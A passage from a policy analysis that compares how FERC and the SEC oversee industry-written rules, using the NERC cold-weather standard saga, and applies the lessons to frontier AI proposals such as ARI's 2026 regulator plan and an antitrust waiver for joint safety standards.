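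Moot, who had been FERC's general counsel and later represented electric utilities, thought FERC was interfering too much. He wanted it to set broad goals and then approve any proposal for which NERC had a rational explanation, even if FERC would have chosen differently. He argued that an industry vote balances reliability against cost and produces rules that companies can follow. FERC had already warned in 2006 that a standard must not reflect the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice. *The FERC's Reliability and Enforcement Programs* (2012) describes the same disagreement two years after Moot's article, with FERC officials questioning the consensus process and the industry calling it indispensable.

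### A standard for cold weather

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. Grid operators had to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died. Investigators had recommended winter preparations in reports on cold spells in 2011 and 2018, but a third of the plant owners and operators surveyed after the second report still had no provisions for winter.

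NERC filed EOP-012, a standard on protecting power plants from freezing, in October 2022. FERC approved it in February 2023 but ordered NERC to fix it within 12 months (Federal Register, 2023). As filed, the standard required existing plants to be able to run for only one hour at their local extreme temperature and gave them five years to prepare. Owners could also excuse themselves by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint, with no objective test of what counted as one.

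NERC filed a second version exactly a year later. In its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification* (2024), FERC approved that version too and again ordered changes. It listed five problems, which it called "not new issues", and gave NERC nine months to fix them. Among other things, NERC had to delete the phrases "reasonable cost" and "good business practices" from the permitted excuses.

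This time the industry rejected two drafts. The second got 44.54% of the vote in December 2024, when it needed 67%. Before that ballot closed, NERC's chairman had warned that the board might take "more aggressive action", according to the American Public Power Association. In January 2025 the board used a special rule to bypass the industry vote (NERC 2025). Members of the standards committee, the drafting team and NERC's staff then prepared a text and took public comments. NERC filed it on April 10, two weeks after FERC's deadline.

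FERC approved the third version on September 18, 2025. The table shows how the text changed.

| Subject | Version 1 (filed October 2022) | Version 2 (filed February 2024) | Version 3 (filed April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses for not protecting a plant | Any technical, commercial or operational constraint | A defined term that still referred to "reasonable cost" | A list of circumstances |
| Who decides whether an excuse is valid | The owner | The owner, with a written justification | The enforcement body, usually a regional one |
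| How long an existing plant must be able to run in extreme cold | One hour | No one-hour limit | No one-hour limit |
| Deadline for repairs and upgrades | None | 24 or 48 months, which the owner could extend with a justification | Usually 24 or 48 months, with approval needed to extend; before the next December for a plant that has frozen |

FERC got most of what it asked for. The phrase "reasonable cost" is gone from the list of excuses, but the list does cover a plant that would close early if its owner had to pay for the work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wanted that excuse removed, and a council of grid operators called it subjective. In its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025), FERC declined to send the standard back again because it thought letting companies carry out a settled rule mattered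 more than improving it further. It told NERC to report every two years until 2034 on how often owners use the excuses and whether the reviewers apply them consistently.

FERC also changed version 3's start date itself, moving it to October 1, 2025. NERC's timetable would have delayed version 3 for at least three months after approval, into the winter. FERC reasoned that the industry had known about most of the changes for over a year.

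#### How much delay did the procedure cause?

Nearly 35 months passed between NERC's first filing and FERC's approval of version 3. FERC's three reviews took about 13 of those months, and NERC's two rounds of redrafting took the rest. The grid still had some rules during the delay. In August 2021 FERC had approved a requirement for plants to have cold-weather plans, and version 2 was in force before version 3 replaced it. Because FERC approved a flawed standard and ordered a better one, it had a rule to enforce while NERC worked on the next.

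Other standards have met similar resistance. The first draft of a standard on planning the grid for extreme weather received 18.69% support, according to NERC, although NERC had shortened the comment and voting periods to meet a FERC deadline. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025) records that the fourth draft passed with 73.71% and that NERC filed it in December 2024, about 18 months after FERC's order. In August 2024, NERC (2024) reported that its board had invoked the special rule for equipment that connects solar panels and batteries to the grid.

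These cases are good evidence that an industry vote can slow down a rule the regulator has already demanded. They are weaker evidence that it makes the final rule laxer. A vote against a draft doesn't show whether the voter wanted a laxer standard or a clearer one, and nobody knows what FERC would have written on its own. FERC might also have needed years to learn enough about thousands of different plants to write the rule itself.

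### How securities rules change

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Stock exchanges write rules for their own members. FINRA and the exchanges must file any rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has more power over the text of proposed changes than FERC does, but less time to review them.

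The SEC publishes a proposed change and invites comments. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* then gives it 45 days to approve the change, disapprove it or open formal proceedings. The SEC can extend this period to 90 days. Proceedings must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses a deadline, the change counts as approved.

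Some rule changes, such as fee changes and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA or an exchange files them. The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days and then review it in the ordinary way. A body that can present a new policy as an interpretation can therefore apply it before having to defend it to the SEC.

The SEC's greatest advantage is its power to add to, delete or replace the rules of FINRA and the exchanges on its own initiative. To do so, it must publish its text and reasons, accept written comments and hear oral presentations. This power does not extend to clearing agencies, which settle trades, and its use must serve the purposes of the securities laws. In *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule on shareholders' voting rights that the SEC had imposed on the exchanges.

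| Question | FERC and electricity standards | SEC and securities rules |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agency start a change? | Yes, by ordering NERC to propose one | Yes, by proposing its own text |
| Can it rewrite a rule? | No | Yes, except for clearing agencies |
| How long does it have to decide? | The statute sets no deadline | At most 240 days after publication |
| What happens if it does nothing? | The existing standard stays | The proposed change takes effect |

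Suppose an industry body proposes lowering a rule from 6 to 4 on the strictness scale, and the agency is too busy to respond. An electricity standard would stay at 6, while a securities rule would fall to 4. If the proposal were to raise the rule from 4 to 6, the electricity standard would stay at 4 and the securities rule would rise to 6. A deadline protects the public from delay, but when silence counts as approval, it also means the industry's text takes effect unless the agency acts.

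### Strong and weak approvers

The value of being able to rewrite a rule depends on how far apart the industry and the agency are. Suppose a rule stands at 4, the industry wants 3 and the agency wants 8. An agency that can only accept or reject proposals will get none, because the industry prefers 4 to anything the agency would accept. An agency with FERC's powers can order a proposal, but the industry may propose only 5. The agency can approve 5, which it prefers to 4, and then order another proposal. If each round gains one point and takes 15 months, about as long as each round of the cold-weather standard, the agency reaches 8 in five years. An agency with the SEC's powers could propose 8 itself.

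A regulator also needs knowledge to rewrite a proposal or to refuse one usefully. FERC's staff had investigated the 2021 blackout, so they knew that freezing equipment was its leading cause and could see which clauses would let owners avoid fixing it. They had less success with an earlier standard on keeping trees away from power lines. According to Moot, FERC's staff thought NERC's version was too lax, NERC pointed to the technical work behind it, and FERC gave way. NERC may have been right, but if FERC couldn't judge the technical work, NERC had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the decision, even though FERC had the formal right to refuse.

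Deadlines help an agency when they bind the industry. FERC's nine-month limit gave NERC's board a reason to override the voters. Without it, the drafting team could have kept looking for a text that two-thirds of the voters would support. The board's independence mattered as much as the deadline. The law requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own and operate the grid, and a board that answered to plant owners might have let the deadline pass. Binding deadlines and an independent board would matter in the same way for Hassabis's industry-funded AI body.

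As in the setter model, a strict default strengthens an approver only if the approver is willing to accept it. When FERC received the first cold-weather standard, the grid had no equivalent requirement for plants to withstand the cold, which helps explain why FERC approved the standard despite its many faults.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan that would deny AI developers the role that power companies have. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator write minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. The plan would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

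Developers would still write their own frameworks, but each would have to meet the federal standards. Developers could also contribute research and evidence to the next revision. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest expertise, but insists that "input is different from authorship". In a companion article, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments.

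Private verifiers would eventually help check compliance, in three phases:

- At first, government examiners do all the work, because no healthy market in independent verification exists yet.
- Once enough verifiers qualify, a government team and a verifier that the developer picks both examine the developer in each area of risk.
- Later, the developer picks one verifier and the government assigns another, while government teams keep doing some examinations in every area.

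The verifiers would pass information and assessments to the regulator for the next revision of the standards, but could not make or interpret the rules. Only the government would judge whether a framework was good enough. Developers would pay for examinations through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from one developer.

This would give the regulator most of what FERC lacked in the cold-weather case. The regulator would write the text itself, have its own examiners and need nobody's vote. No revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. A developer could not gain by stalling a revision unless it expected the new standard to be stricter. The FRONTIER Act would also let a federal official write standards, but that official could later lower them.

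The same provision could make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the regulator requires 20 days of testing and a better method later finds the same problems in 5. ARI would allow the shorter test, because the public would be just as safe. But if the 20-day rule had simply been stricter than necessary, the regulator could not relax it. A regulator that knows this may start with weak standards to avoid being stuck with overly strict ones.

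Senator Thomas's objection also applies here, perhaps with more force. Writing standards for frontier models takes expertise that few people outside the companies have. ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers for the regulator, and thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably not enough examiners. If Congress gave the regulator powers but not enough staff, the regulator would depend on what developers and verifiers told it. Verifiers picked by developers would have some reason to report that the existing standards were working well.

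The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Legislators could let it lapse if it had failed, but those who prefer no federal rule could also wait for it to expire. State laws would soften the effect of expiry, since ARI would leave them in place and let states go beyond the federal standards.

### An antitrust waiver for joint safety standards

Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers can coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies resisted the request and questioned whether it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS.

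US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some types of agreement without considering the justification. A promise by rival laboratories not to release models above a certain capability could look like one of these, because the companies would be agreeing on when to bring products to market. One Lawfare article makes this argument about a joint pause, and another adds that fear of an investigation may deter useful cooperation. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

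The case for a waiver follows from the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its commitment to pause. Suppose three developers each keep their safeguards at 4. Each would accept 6 if the others did, but none will move first, because stronger safeguards cost money and delay releases. With a joint standard, all three could move to 6 without waiting for Congress. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also told the antitrust agencies that cooperation between AI companies can help competition.

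But the same permission could let the companies agree on weaker safeguards. Developers sometimes compete on safety, and Anthropic's current policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar. If three developers' safeguards rated 4, 5 and 7, the first two might welcome a joint standard of 5 because it would relieve the pressure to catch up with the third. If the standard also needed everyone's consent, the least careful developer could block anything stricter. Customers or insurers might then expect a small company that had no part in the talks to follow rules its largest competitors had written.

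A waiver alone would give developers the right to both propose and approve standards, which is more control than power companies ever had. Congress could reduce that control by limiting the waiver to standards that a public agency had approved. It could also let the agency order revisions, as in the electricity system, or write its own standards, as in the securities system.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. The department can answer in a business review letter, and it did so quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, as ProMarket recounts. The letter doesn't rule out later enforcement but makes it much less likely. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also began asking for comments on new guidance for competitors that work together. Either route could give developers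 some legal certainty without an antitrust exemption. But officials would be judging the effect on competition, so a weak safety standard could pass as easily as a strict one.
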